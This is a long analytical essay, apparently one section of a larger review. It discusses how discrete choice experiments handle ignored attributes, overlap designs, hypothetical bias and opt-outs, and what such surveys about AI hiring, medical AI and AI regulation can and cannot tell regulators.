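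Eye tracking has also cast doubt on the latent class model's assumption that a person ignores the same attributes in every task. Genie and Ryan cite a study of conventional and complementary medicine by Spinks and Mortimer, in which most people processed the information inconsistently from one task to the next and skipped more attributes when tasks were more complex. A respondent may therefore use error rates in an easy task and ignore them in a hard one, and a model that puts people into fixed classes will misdescribe both choices.

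### Indifferent, confused or disengaged

Suppose a rule would put a human in charge of every hiring decision in the invented example but cause 15 more wrongful rejections per hundred qualified applicants. Whether the rule is a good idea depends on why half of the applicants in the example ignored the error rate.

| Why half ignored the error rate | Effect of the rule on them | Effect on the other half | Average effect |
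|---|---|---|---|
| They do not mind errors | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| They mind errors as much as the others but skipped the row | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If the respondents who ignored errors don't care about them, the averaged rate of 20 points is the right one for judging the rule's average effect, although opinion on the rule would be evenly split. If they skipped the row on errors to save effort, the right rate is 10 points, and the rule would make everyone worse off.

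If half of the applicants click at random instead, they ignore both the human role and the error rate. Like other noise, this shrinks AMCEs but leaves the trade-off rate at 10, so random clicking distorts trade-off rates less than ignoring a single attribute does.

Interviews can help identify why respondents ignore an attribute. Before the pain survey, one person who had ignored the price told the Aberdeen researchers that "if it was going to help me, I would pay for it", which is close to indifference to price, at least for the amounts in the survey. Another objected that "morally, there shouldn't be that question, it should be free". This person had read the cost and refused to use it, so treating their willingness to pay as infinite would misrepresent them, and so would excluding them.

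Confusion can also look like non-attendance. The Ethiopian health workers apparently preferred a salary 20% below average to an average one. Arora and colleagues suspect that some people assumed "20%" meant 20% more. A mistake like this could push the salary coefficient towards zero among people who care a great deal about pay.

Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of disengagement among 1,432 Australians who made 21 choices between states of health. They compared people who used every attribute, according to the model, with people who used none:

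| | Used every attribute (493 people) | Used none (234 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for the 21 tasks | 6.3 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Always chose the same side | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Found the tasks difficult | 10% | 17% |
| Said they considered the whole description | 83% | 56% |

(The last two rows cover only people who answered those questions.)

The second group was less engaged on average, since nine seconds is little time to compare two descriptions with five attributes each. But more than half of those who answered said they had considered everything, and some may have been careful people with weak or unusual preferences. Jiang and colleagues suggest excluding people who used no attributes and running extra checks on those who used only some. This would remove many careless answers, but it could make the public look more decided than it is.

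### Whether the design makes people ignore attributes

If people skip attributes because the tasks are hard, they should skip fewer when the tasks are easier. One way to simplify a task is level overlap, where both options have the same level on some attributes, leaving fewer differences to compare. Overlap also stops people from relying on a single favourite attribute, because in some tasks that attribute is the same for both options.

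Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of eight designs. They constructed the tasks using four methods, and with each method they made one design without overlap and one in which two of the five attributes always matched.

| Method | Used every attribute: no overlap | With overlap | Used none: no overlap | With overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 28% | 31% | 15% | 22% |
| Ngene software | 25% | 54% | 9% | 23% |
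| SAS software | 22% | 49% | 12% | 18% |
| Bayesian efficient design | 23% | 28% | 18% | 14% |

Overlap increased full attendance with every method, though by very different amounts. With three of the four methods, it also increased the estimated share of people who used no attributes. Overlap makes the task easier, so it is unlikely to have caused more random clicking. Some people probably moved between classes because the model could no longer separate partial attention from none, which suggests that the individual percentages are unreliable. The model also assumes that everyone who uses an attribute gives it the same weight, so the estimates of how many people ignored an attribute may include people who cared about it only slightly, as they did in Ethiopia.

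In *Effect of level overlap and color coding on attribute non-attendance* (2018), Marcel Jonker and colleagues tested overlap and colour coding, separately and together, in a randomised experiment with five groups. Without either, respondents used two of the five attributes on average. Overlap or colour coding alone raised this to three, and the combination raised it to four. The share who abandoned the survey fell from 14% to 8%.

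A companion paper makes the effect of colour alone less convincing. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, measured how consistent the choices of 3,320 Dutch adults were. Overlap made choices 33% more consistent, and overlap with colour made them 64% to 67% more consistent, depending on the type of colouring. Colour alone made almost no difference, although we might expect choices to become at least somewhat easier to predict if colour had led people to use a third attribute.

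Overlap and colour also changed the preferences that the survey measured. Overlap reduced the extra emphasis that people put on the first and last attributes in the list. Shades of purple that darkened as health got worse made people distinguish more sharply between "slight" and "moderate" problems. Highlighting the rows that differed made them give more weight to severe problems and less to moderate ones. Jonker and colleagues consider most of these changes improvements, but researchers can't assume that adding colour only makes a survey easier to read.

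Overlap can also hide how people would decide in real life. Someone who looks only at mobility whenever it differs between the options will have to consider pain when mobility is the same. Their answers then show a preference about pain, but not that they would give up any mobility for less pain.

In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Australians as they completed such tasks. Overlap, where both options have the same level of an attribute, made the tasks easier, especially with colour. But it sometimes led people to ignore the matching attributes when the options differed in length of life. This matters because severe pain in both options should affect how much an extra two years is worth.

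The vaccine survey had a simple design with only four attributes, yet it produced high estimates of non-attendance. Xiao and colleagues did not vary the design, so their study can't show whether it contributed to non-attendance. Whether respondents find an attribute credible could matter as much as how complex the survey is. In the survey about pain programmes, people who had paid for similar services were less likely to belong to the classes in which cost had no effect. Job seekers who doubt that anyone could know how often a hiring system wrongly rejects people might likewise ignore that attribute, even if the layout is clear.

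### How much non-attendance an AI survey could hide

An attention check doesn't detect non-attendance, because someone can pass it and still ignore one attribute in every task. But published averages do limit how many respondents could have ignored an attribute. If every applicant in the hiring experiment had always chosen the system with fewer errors, the AMCE of a 10% rather than a 30% error rate would have been about 67 percentage points. The actual effect was 28.5 points, so at least 43% of applicants must have used the error rates.

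The same reasoning gives a minimum for the other features. The largest possible effect is 50 points for a two-level feature, and also for having a human decide rather than the AI alone.

| Feature | Actual effect (percentage points) | Minimum share who used it |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides | 27.2 | 54% |
| Error rate | 28.5 | 43% |
| Appeal | 15.6 | 31% |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | 26% |
| Explanation | 12.8 | 26% |
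| Bias audit | 6.8 | 14% |

The true shares of applicants who considered these attributes are probably much higher, since few people always choose by a single attribute. Still, the averages alone can't rule out that 57% of applicants ignored the error rates or that 86% ignored the bias audit. The audit's small effect could therefore mean that most applicants care little about audits or that most never read that row.

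Non-attendance could also explain one of the experiment's main results, that applicants did not value an appeal more when the system made more errors, because someone who ignores the error rate can't respond to it. But the result largely holds even if many applicants did ignore it. The upper end of the confidence interval for the change was 2.2 points. If half of the applicants had ignored the error rates and contributed nothing to the change, the limit for the other half would be 4.4 points, still below the five points that Wang and colleagues had decided to treat as negligible. The limit would reach about five only at the extreme of 57%.

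Because the hiring survey set levels at random, an average of about 2.6 of the six features were the same for both systems. This overlap should have encouraged applicants to use more than one or two features. Other researchers could use the published data to estimate non-attendance with both of the models that Arora and colleagues compared. Each applicant made eight choices, one more than each Ethiopian health worker, and the sample is almost five times as large. In a new survey, researchers could also ask applicants which rows they had ignored and why, then compare these answers with the applicants' choices.

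## Comparisons between stated and actual choices

Survey respondents can weigh the attributes carefully and still behave differently when the choice is real. Economists call this difference between stated and actual choices hypothetical bias. Researchers can measure it directly by following up with respondents to see what they do. Health researchers have done this mainly for services that people can accept or decline, such as vaccinations and screening tests.

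### How often the predictions came true

*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) found only eight studies that compared stated with actual choices, and could pool the results of six. Each of the six used survey answers to predict whether a person would take up a service. The pooled sensitivity, the share of correct predictions among people who took up the service, was 88% (95% confidence interval 81% to 92%). The pooled specificity, the share among people who did not, was 34% (23% to 46%), so the experiments wrongly predicted uptake for about two-thirds of the people who declined.

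Overall, the experiments correctly predicted 636 of 844 choices (75%). Predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 638 times, because 76% of the people took up the service. The table shows the results for each service, calculated from the counts that Quaife and colleagues extracted.

| Service | Took it up | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing device for sleep apnoea, France | 94% | 78% |
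| Oral appliance for sleep apnoea, France | 96% | 73% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns, Netherlands | 84% | 80% |
| Treatment of latent tuberculosis, Canada | 75% | 82% |
| Lifestyle programme for diabetes, Netherlands | 76% | 74% |
| Chlamydia screening, United Kingdom | 96% | 81% |
| Health checks in pharmacies, United Kingdom | 27% | 52% |

Only the tuberculosis survey did better than predicting the more common outcome for everyone. This is a harsh standard, because nobody knows the more common outcome before a service exists. The predictions were still somewhat informative, because people who took up a service were more likely to have a "yes" prediction than people who declined. But no standard correction would fix the errors, because predicted uptake was too high in the pharmacy survey (69% for a health check, against an actual 27%) and too low in the chlamydia survey (81%, against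 96%). Two of the Dutch studies also followed up only about a quarter of their respondents, who may have been unusually keen.

*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), an update that pools ten studies, reports a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%, with a confidence interval for specificity of 32% to 72%. A summary measure of accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, was 0.81, up from 0.60 before the update. Specificity was higher in clinical settings and in studies whose models allowed for differences between people.

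### Where the figure of 93% comes from

The 2026 systematic review of medical AI supports its case for choice experiments by stating that they have correctly predicted more than 93% of choices. That figure comes from de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues (2019), in *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* They asked 2,480 Dutch adults to complete 16 choice tasks about either flu vaccination or bowel cancer screening. Halfway through, they added a question that imitated the real decision, asking whether people would be vaccinated or screened. The figure refers to the models' predictions of answers to this hypothetical question, not of behaviour. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues are open about this and present the test as a minimum that a choice experiment should pass.

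"Correctly predicted" here means the average probability that the model gave to the answer each person chose. The table shows results for the version of the survey with three options per task, which produced the highest figures.

| | Flu vaccination | Bowel cancer screening |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would take part | 61.2% | 92.9% |
| Score of a simple logit model | 51.5% | 79.9% |
| Score of the full model | 93.6% | 97.1% |

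The simple model assumes that everyone has the same preferences. Since the extra question described the same vaccination to everyone, the model gave everyone the same probability of accepting it. Without information about individuals, no model could score above 61.2% for vaccination or 92.9% for screening, however well it measured the average weight of each attribute.

The full model included people's attitudes and past behaviour, as well as each person's tendency to refuse, estimated from their answers to the other tasks. Having had a flu vaccination the year before had a coefficient of about 9 in favour of vaccination, compared with only about 1 for reducing the risk of severe side effects from 100 in a million to one in a million. The model's success therefore shows mainly that people who usually accept flu vaccinations say they will accept another.

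Huls's doctoral thesis, *Saying yes, doing no?* (2022), compared survey answers with real participation in Dutch bowel cancer screening. The models correctly predicted 95% of answers to a held-out choice task and 90% of actual decisions. The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks because most people took part in the screening. If at least 90% did, predicting participation for everyone would have been at least as accurate. Models that allowed for differences between people fitted the survey answers better but hardly improved predictions for individuals. Huls also warns that recruiting people by letter left substantial scope for selection bias.

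### Why take-up does not test the weights

Even a perfect prediction of take-up would be weak evidence about the weight of each attribute. In a logit model, the probability that someone accepts a service depends on the sum of the person's general attitude to the service and the part-worths of its levels. An existing service has only one set of levels, so its take-up can't show how much each attribute contributes to that sum.

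Suppose an insurer's AI system offers human review and a low error rate, and 88% of customers accept it. If half would accept it without either feature, this result fits with a model in which review adds 2 units of utility and the low error rate adds nothing. It fits just as well with a model in which the low error rate adds 2 units and review adds nothing. The two models' predictions differ only if the system changes. If the insurer drops human review, acceptance falls to 50% under the first model and stays at 88% under the second.

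To test attribute weights, researchers need to observe real choices between services whose attributes differ. None of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested whether trade-off rates or willingness to pay matched real behaviour. Policymakers would most want these two measures from a survey about AI, for example to learn how many extra errors people would accept in return for a human decision.

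### Surveys that do not let people refuse

In a forced choice between two options, as in the hiring experiment, respondents choose exactly half of the systems they see, even if they dislike them all. Applicants chose 60.4% of the systems in which a human decided after AI suggestions, which means that these systems did better than the average of 50%, not that 60.4% of applicants would accept such a system.

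In the invented insurer survey, one system has a utility of 2.5 and the other 1.5, so 73% of customers choose the first when they have to pick one. That share depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so it doesn't show how many customers would refuse both systems if they could. About 6% would refuse if refusing had a utility of 0, and about 90% would if it had a utility of 5.

Researchers still use forced choices to study uptake. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, a study of public preferences and predicted uptake, asked people to choose between two screening options without letting them decline both. Such tasks can show which option people prefer, but not how many would take neither.

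An option to refuse, known as an opt-out, can also change the trade-offs. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, gave 781 Dutch people with type 2 diabetes nine choices between lifestyle programmes with an opt-out and the same nine without one. About a fifth of them refused every programme. The order of importance of the attributes stayed the same, but the amounts people would pay each year did not:

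| Change in the programme | Forced choice | With an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| General rather than flexible exercise schedule | €44 | €19 |
| Individual consultations rather than groups of ten | €114 | €134 |
| Ten kilograms of extra weight loss | €77 | €98 |

Only the change for the exercise schedule was statistically significant. The schedule's coefficient fell by about two-thirds when people could refuse. The coefficients for consultations and weight loss hardly changed, but their monetary values rose because the coefficient on cost fell by about a fifth.

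People with less education opted out more often, as did those who saw the opt-out in the first half of the questionnaire, before they had practised on forced choices. Veldwijk and colleagues suspect that some people opted out because the tasks were difficult, rather than because they disliked the programmes. They suggest asking people to choose one programme and then asking whether they would actually take part, which measures refusal and keeps the information about trade-offs.

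The hiring survey could do the same by asking applicants whether they would still apply to an employer that used the system they had just chosen. Veldwijk and colleagues recommend an opt-out for predicting participation whenever people can refuse in real life. People can't refuse some AI systems, such as facial recognition that police use to identify them. A forced choice may be realistic in those cases, but it still can't show that the public finds either system acceptable.

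### Asking people to answer as if the choice were real

Hypothetical bias may be larger when people state how much they would pay than when they state whether they would take something up. Quaife and colleagues cite earlier reviews, mostly of research outside health, in which the median overstatement or other bias in willingness to pay ranged from 25% to 300%. A cheap-talk script, which asks people to answer as if they really had to pay, might reduce this bias.

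In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) tested such a script with 651 Dutch adults. Participants chose between policies for reviving donor organs otherwise unsuitable for transplantation. The policies differed in the number of deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life after a transplant and the increase in everyone's monthly health premium. One randomly chosen group saw no script, another saw the script, and a third saw it and answered a question about it. The last column of the table divides the value of better quality of life by the value of preventing one death.

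| Version | Monthly payment for 100 fewer deaths | Monthly payment for good rather than moderate quality of life | Deaths prevented that people value as much as better quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No script | €3.72 | €21.09 | 567 |
| Script | €2.79 | €20.14 | 722 |
| Script and question | €2.39 | €21.27 | 890 |

The script significantly reduced what people would pay to prevent deaths but had no significant effect on what they would pay for quality of life. If it had only made people take the cost more seriously, both amounts would have fallen by the same proportion. In the group that also answered the question, the payment for quality of life would then have been about €13.60 instead of the estimated €21.27. So although the script was about money, it also seems to have changed how much people valued one health outcome relative to the other.

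Without the script, people with religious beliefs would pay €6.69 more a month than other people to avoid policies that saved money at the expense of patients' lives or health. With the script, this gap disappeared. In a survey about AI, a script might likewise have the most effect on people who object to certain systems on principle.

Smeele and colleagues had no data on real payments, so they can't say whether the lower amounts are closer to what people would actually pay. Huls collected some real choices in a second study, on food, and found that cheap talk made little or no difference to how well the survey predicted them. That comparison is weak because only a limited number of respondents provided real choices.

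The size of the bias may depend on the type of good. Smeele and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, who found significant hypothetical bias for a morally important public good but not for an ordinary private one. They attributed this to people's desire to see themselves in a good light. An audit for discrimination appeals to similar motives, so people may overstate what they would give up for it more than what they would pay for a faster diagnosis.

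### What a comparison for AI would need

None of the 27 studies in the 2026 review of medical AI compared stated with actual choices. The hiring and regulation experiments also used only hypothetical options. Kim and Song's experiment on AI advice comes closer to observing actual choices, because it recorded how far people moved towards an AI's suggestions. But it measured how much people rely on one system, not what they would give up to have another.

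Part of the difficulty is that people can't see many of the features they are supposed to be choosing between:

| Feature of a hiring system | What an applicant can observe |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Whether it arrives and makes sense |
| Appeal | How it works, but only after a rejection |
| Who decides | Usually only what the employer says |
| Wrongful rejections | The applicant's own result, but rarely whether it was a mistake |
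| Bias audit | Nothing, unless someone announces it |

People learn little about a system's error rate from experience. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers that use the same system, and knows that every rejection is a mistake. If the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, there is a 38% chance of two or fewer rejections. With a 10% error rate, the chance is 93%. Ten applications would therefore often fail to reveal a threefold difference in error rates, and real applicants don't know which rejections are mistakes.

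If applicants ignored error rates in real life, it might be because they did not know them, so this would not prove that the survey had overstated how much they care. A fair comparison would give people the same information in both settings. An employer with two systems of known accuracy could publish their error rates, randomly assign human review to one of them, and let applicants choose between them. Researchers could then compare how applicants trade off errors against review with how survey respondents do.

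Some features would be easier to test. Where applicants can request human evaluation from the start, an employer only has to count the requests. To test an audit, the employer could audit its system, tell a random half of the people who begin an application, and compare how many in each half finish. If about 80% normally finish, the study would need roughly 6,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise of two percentage points in the completion rate. It would measure the effect of being told about an audit, which is also the only information about the audit that applicants in the hiring survey had.

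## What health agencies accept and what AI studies can support

Medical regulators have considered choice experiments for more than a decade. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on preference studies of medical devices in 2016 and replaced it in March 2026. Device makers do not have to submit such studies, but the Federal Register (2026) lists many decisions they can inform, from permission for a clinical trial to approval and enforcement. According to Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, attributes that do not match what a trial measured carry little weight, and researchers should leave cost out. Willingness to pay, a standard result in health economics, is therefore of little use to the FDA.

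The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, is preparing E22, a guideline on patient preference studies for drugs. The draft went out for public comment in late 2025, and the FDA released it in the United States as *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*. In *ICH E22 Update on draft Technical Document*, a presentation for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), Pignatti (2026) expected the final version in December 2026. *ICH E22*, a session announcement from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, gives 2027.

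### What the draft guideline asks for

Under the draft, the levels should at least cover the values that researchers expect in the clinical trials, in both the treatment and control groups, and researchers should generally not extrapolate beyond them. The draft also distinguishes the importance of an attribute from the importance of each unit of change in it, which are easy to confuse.

Other recommendations concern wording and answer quality. Researchers should avoid calling a level "good" or "bad" and try to prevent framing effects, order effects and recoding. They can add a task with a dominated option or analyse whether people ignored attributes, but most such checks cannot prove which answers to delete. Researchers who delete answers should also report the results with those answers included.

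The draft does not ask researchers to vary the range at random, and it mentions the number of levels only as a factor in sample size. A study could follow every recommendation and still contain an unnoticed range effect.

In *Have Your Say*, Du Four, Hurt and colleagues list the EMA's opinion on PREFER and ISPOR's good-practice reports among the sources for the E22 draft. PREFER was a European research project that developed a framework for planning preference studies. The EMA's favourable opinion on it, issued in 2022, concerns study planning in general, so regulators still have to judge each study separately. One of the ISPOR reports covers statistical methods and describes conditional logit. The E22 draft points readers to both organisations' work but does not formally endorse it.

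### Weight loss in exchange for risk

The FDA's best-known case is a study of weight-loss devices, *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (2015). Martin Ho of the FDA and colleagues asked 540 American adults with obesity to choose between hypothetical devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features. They calculated how much weight loss patients would require to accept a given risk. A risk-tolerant patient would accept a device with a 0.01% risk of death in return for losing about 10% of their body weight for five years.

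Gebben reports in *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle* that the FDA considered this study when it approved its first obesity device in almost a decade. The device's trial had missed its main target for weight loss, but the survey indicated that some patients would accept the risks for a smaller benefit. The FDA also relied on the trial results and the advice of an expert panel.

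Such a calculation helps only if the device's actual benefits and risks fall within the range of levels that people saw. A survey in which the smallest weight loss was 20% could not show whether patients would accept the same risks for a loss of 9%.

Preference data do not always have much influence. Pignatti describes a test in which regulatory agency staff rated the balance of benefits and risks of hypothetical treatments from 0 to 10. All the treatments had small benefits and rare but significant side effects. A favourable preference study raised the average rating from 4.5 to 6.1 in dermatology, but only from 5.5 to 5.7 in oncology. The presentation gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, so the difference between the two fields could be due to chance. In a separate EMA survey from 2025, the barriers to using preference studies included doubts about their validity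 and a lack of standard methods.

### Why complete reporting is not enough

The DIRECT checklist sets a standard for reporting choice experiments in health. *A reporting checklist for discrete choice experiments in health*, by Ride, Goranitis and colleagues, explains the checklist's 26 items with examples. Authors should list every attribute and level, explain where the levels came from and state whether respondents could refuse all the options. They should also report any randomisation and any respondents they removed.

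The checklist covers what researchers did, not whether their choices were appropriate. Ride and colleagues note that not every experiment needs random variation in presentation or tests for irrational answers, and they take no position on removing people who fail such tests. A study of AI diagnosis could vary accuracy from 60% to 100% and waiting time by only half an hour, and it would get a perfect score if it described this fully, even though its ranking of accuracy above speed would depend on those ranges.

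In the systematic review of medical AI, the average study reported 84% of the items, but only 14 of the 27 studies reported on randomisation, and only 10 reported which effects their design could identify, such as interactions between attributes.

Complete reporting makes a study much easier to judge, because a reader who has the levels and coefficients can recalculate an attribute's importance for a narrower range. This recalculation assumes that respondents shown the narrower range would give each unit the same weight, which can only be tested with a second group of respondents.

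### Six conditions for surveys about AI

The first condition is that levels come from real systems. Since the E22 draft also requires values from the control group, the levels should also cover the human process that the AI would replace. For hiring, this requires measuring how often software and recruiters each reject qualified people. Suppose a system rejects 800 of 1,000 applicants. Experts reread 100 of the rejected applications and judge five of those applicants qualified, which suggests about 40 wrongful rejections in total. If 160 of the 200 accepted applicants are qualified, the system wrongly rejects 40 of 200 qualified people, or 20%. A sample of 100 is too small, because with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 36%. Rereading all 800 applications would remove that uncertainty, but not the experts' mistakes.

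Researchers should also state the range with every result. Readers can check a claim such as "a human decision matters about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%" against real systems, but "a human decision matters as much as accuracy" gives them no range to check. Researchers should show a random half of respondents a different range. This requires no extra respondents, although the confidence interval for each half will be about 40% wider than for the whole sample.

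Attributes should have the same number of levels where possible, and researchers should estimate how many people used each attribute. They also need to confirm that respondents are people, since the E22 draft lists AI-generated participants as a possible kind of fraud.

Finally, if a study asks whether people accept AI at all, respondents need a way to refuse both options. Even then, they may accept a system without approving of it. Wang and colleagues asked applicants to rate AI hiring on five-point scales. Intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24, while belief in its legitimacy averaged 2.85, and 7.8% of applicants doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway.

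| Condition | Hiring experiment | Regulation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Levels from real systems | Unclear: error rates of 10% to 30%, with no measured rates alongside | Broad policy aims, not the provisions of actual laws |
| Range stated with the result | Yes | No numerical range |
| Randomised second range | No | No |
| Equal numbers of levels | No: two attributes have three levels, four have two | Yes: two levels each |
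| Estimate of how many people used each attribute | No, but 92% noticed that error rates varied | No, but there was a demanding attention check |
| Option to refuse | No, but applicants rated each system | No, but people rated each proposal |

### Human involvement and 20 points of error

Several of these gaps need not undermine the claim that people prefer an AI system with human involvement, because the claim concerns only the direction of a preference. Applicants in the hiring experiment preferred a human decision at all three error rates, and the Danish and American surveys on medical AI also found that people wanted a clinician involved. A different attribute range would probably change the size of the preference but not its direction.

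An employer could use this result to design a hiring process, and a regulator could use it to argue that applicants should be told who makes the decision. A rule requiring human involvement needs more support, because the survey presented such involvement as adding no cost or delay. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which human reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, or made decisions less accurate when they intervened. Medical regulators do not let preference studies replace evidence of safety and effectiveness, and a preference for human review likewise cannot replace evidence that the review works. A follow-up survey should therefore specify how long the human spends on each application, whether they can overrule the software and how much longer applicants have to wait.

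The claim that human involvement is worth about 20 percentage points of error is much harder to defend. Wang and colleagues do not make this claim, but a reader could easily infer it from their main result. A regulator that used the converted figure of 19 points as a threshold would permit a rule that wrongly rejects 190 more of every 1,000 qualified applicants. Allowing for applicants who ignored the error rates could halve that number.

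For now, the comparison can help a regulator decide what to ask in a consultation. To set a threshold, the regulator would need a trade-off rate from a choice model, estimated separately for two ranges and adjusted for people who ignored the error rates. It would also need to know how much the rate varies between applicants, since a rule that suits the average applicant could harm many others.

### Effectiveness as the most important attribute

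The review's finding that effectiveness matters most is a good reason to tell patients how well a medical AI performs. Effectiveness ranked first in many countries and for many uses, including in several surveys where every attribute had the same number of levels.

The finding is less useful to a developer deciding what to improve next. Developers choose among the improvements they can make, and rarely between the best and worst accuracy in a survey. In the hiring experiment, varying accuracy across its full range had about as large an effect as a human decision. But reducing wrongful rejections by five percentage points would raise the probability that a system is chosen by only about 7 points, while adding an appeal would raise it by 15.6. Matching the appeal would take a reduction of about 11 percentage points.

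Reviewers could make attribute rankings more useful by recalculating each attribute's effect for the actual differences between products on the market. To support a proposed minimum standard of accuracy, a study would have to include systems just above and below it and show what people would give up to move from the less accurate system to the more accurate one.

### Current regulation and what citizens want

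*Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that regulation systematically differs from what citizens want. It bases most of this conclusion on comparing each major power's approach with the average preferences of all seven countries. The table instead compares each approach with the preferences of the people who live under it, using Germany for the European Union.

| | Approach, as the paper describes it | Preferences of its own respondents |
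|---|---|---|
| United States | Innovation, led by the market, national | Safety, government, no clear preference on level |
| China | Rapid innovation with risk management by the state, national | No significant preference on purpose, government, national |
| European Union (Germany) | Safety, public authority, international | Safety, government, international |

The American approach conflicts with American preferences on two of the three attributes. The paper also counts China's national approach as a departure from citizens' preferences, but that approach differs from the seven-country average, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Under the E22 draft, companies should justify using a preference study from one region in another, and the same caution applies here.

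The American mismatch is also only between labels. Respondents chose between proposals that each had one purpose, while real laws usually pursue several. No respondent compared existing American law with an alternative. Someone who chose the safety proposal might think current rules already make AI safe enough.

The experiment shows broad support for regulating AI and gives legislators a reason to consult the public about stronger safety rules, but it cannot show which law should change. To show that, a survey would have to describe the current law and a realistic alternative, including the likely costs of each, and let respondents choose the current law.

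### The case for using imperfect data

Few surveys will meet all six conditions, but officials who ignore preference data still have to weigh accuracy against human involvement. They must then rely on their own judgement or on the organisations that answer consultations, and those views may not match the public's. In the regulation experiment, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than other respondents did.

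An imprecise estimate can also be good enough for a particular decision. Suppose the most the average applicant would accept in exchange for a human decision is an increase in wrongful rejections of somewhere between 10 and 19 percentage points. If human involvement would raise wrongful rejections from 12% to 15%, it is worth having even at the low end of that range. If it would raise them from 12% to 27%, the answer depends on where in the range the true value lies, and the regulator should pay for a better study before deciding. Similarly, in the obesity case, the FDA only had to know whether some patients would accept the device's risks, not every patient's exact exchange rate.

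### Rights and trade-off rates

A more basic objection is that rights should not depend on trade-off rates. EU data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by machines, and rights to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. People keep these rights even if they would trade them for a more accurate system. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that preferences do not settle whether a law is adequate.

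Average effects are an especially poor guide to protections that matter mainly to a minority. Suppose one applicant in ten expects discrimination, and a bias audit raises the probability of choosing a system by 40 percentage points for these applicants and by 3 points for everyone else. The average effect is 6.7 points, close to the 6.8 points in the hiring experiment. A regulator who ranked safeguards by average effect would put the audit last, even though it matters a great deal to the people it is meant to protect.

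This is a convincing argument against using a trade-off rate to decide whether a right should exist. It has less force when the right already exists and the question is how to fulfil it. For example, an appeal could mean a short check within two days or a full review within three weeks, and applicants' preferences are relevant to that choice. New York City's law on hiring software leaves even more to the employer's discretion. Employers must obtain a bias audit and tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but they do not have to provide that process. A survey could test how much applicants value these instructions when employers can refuse the request.
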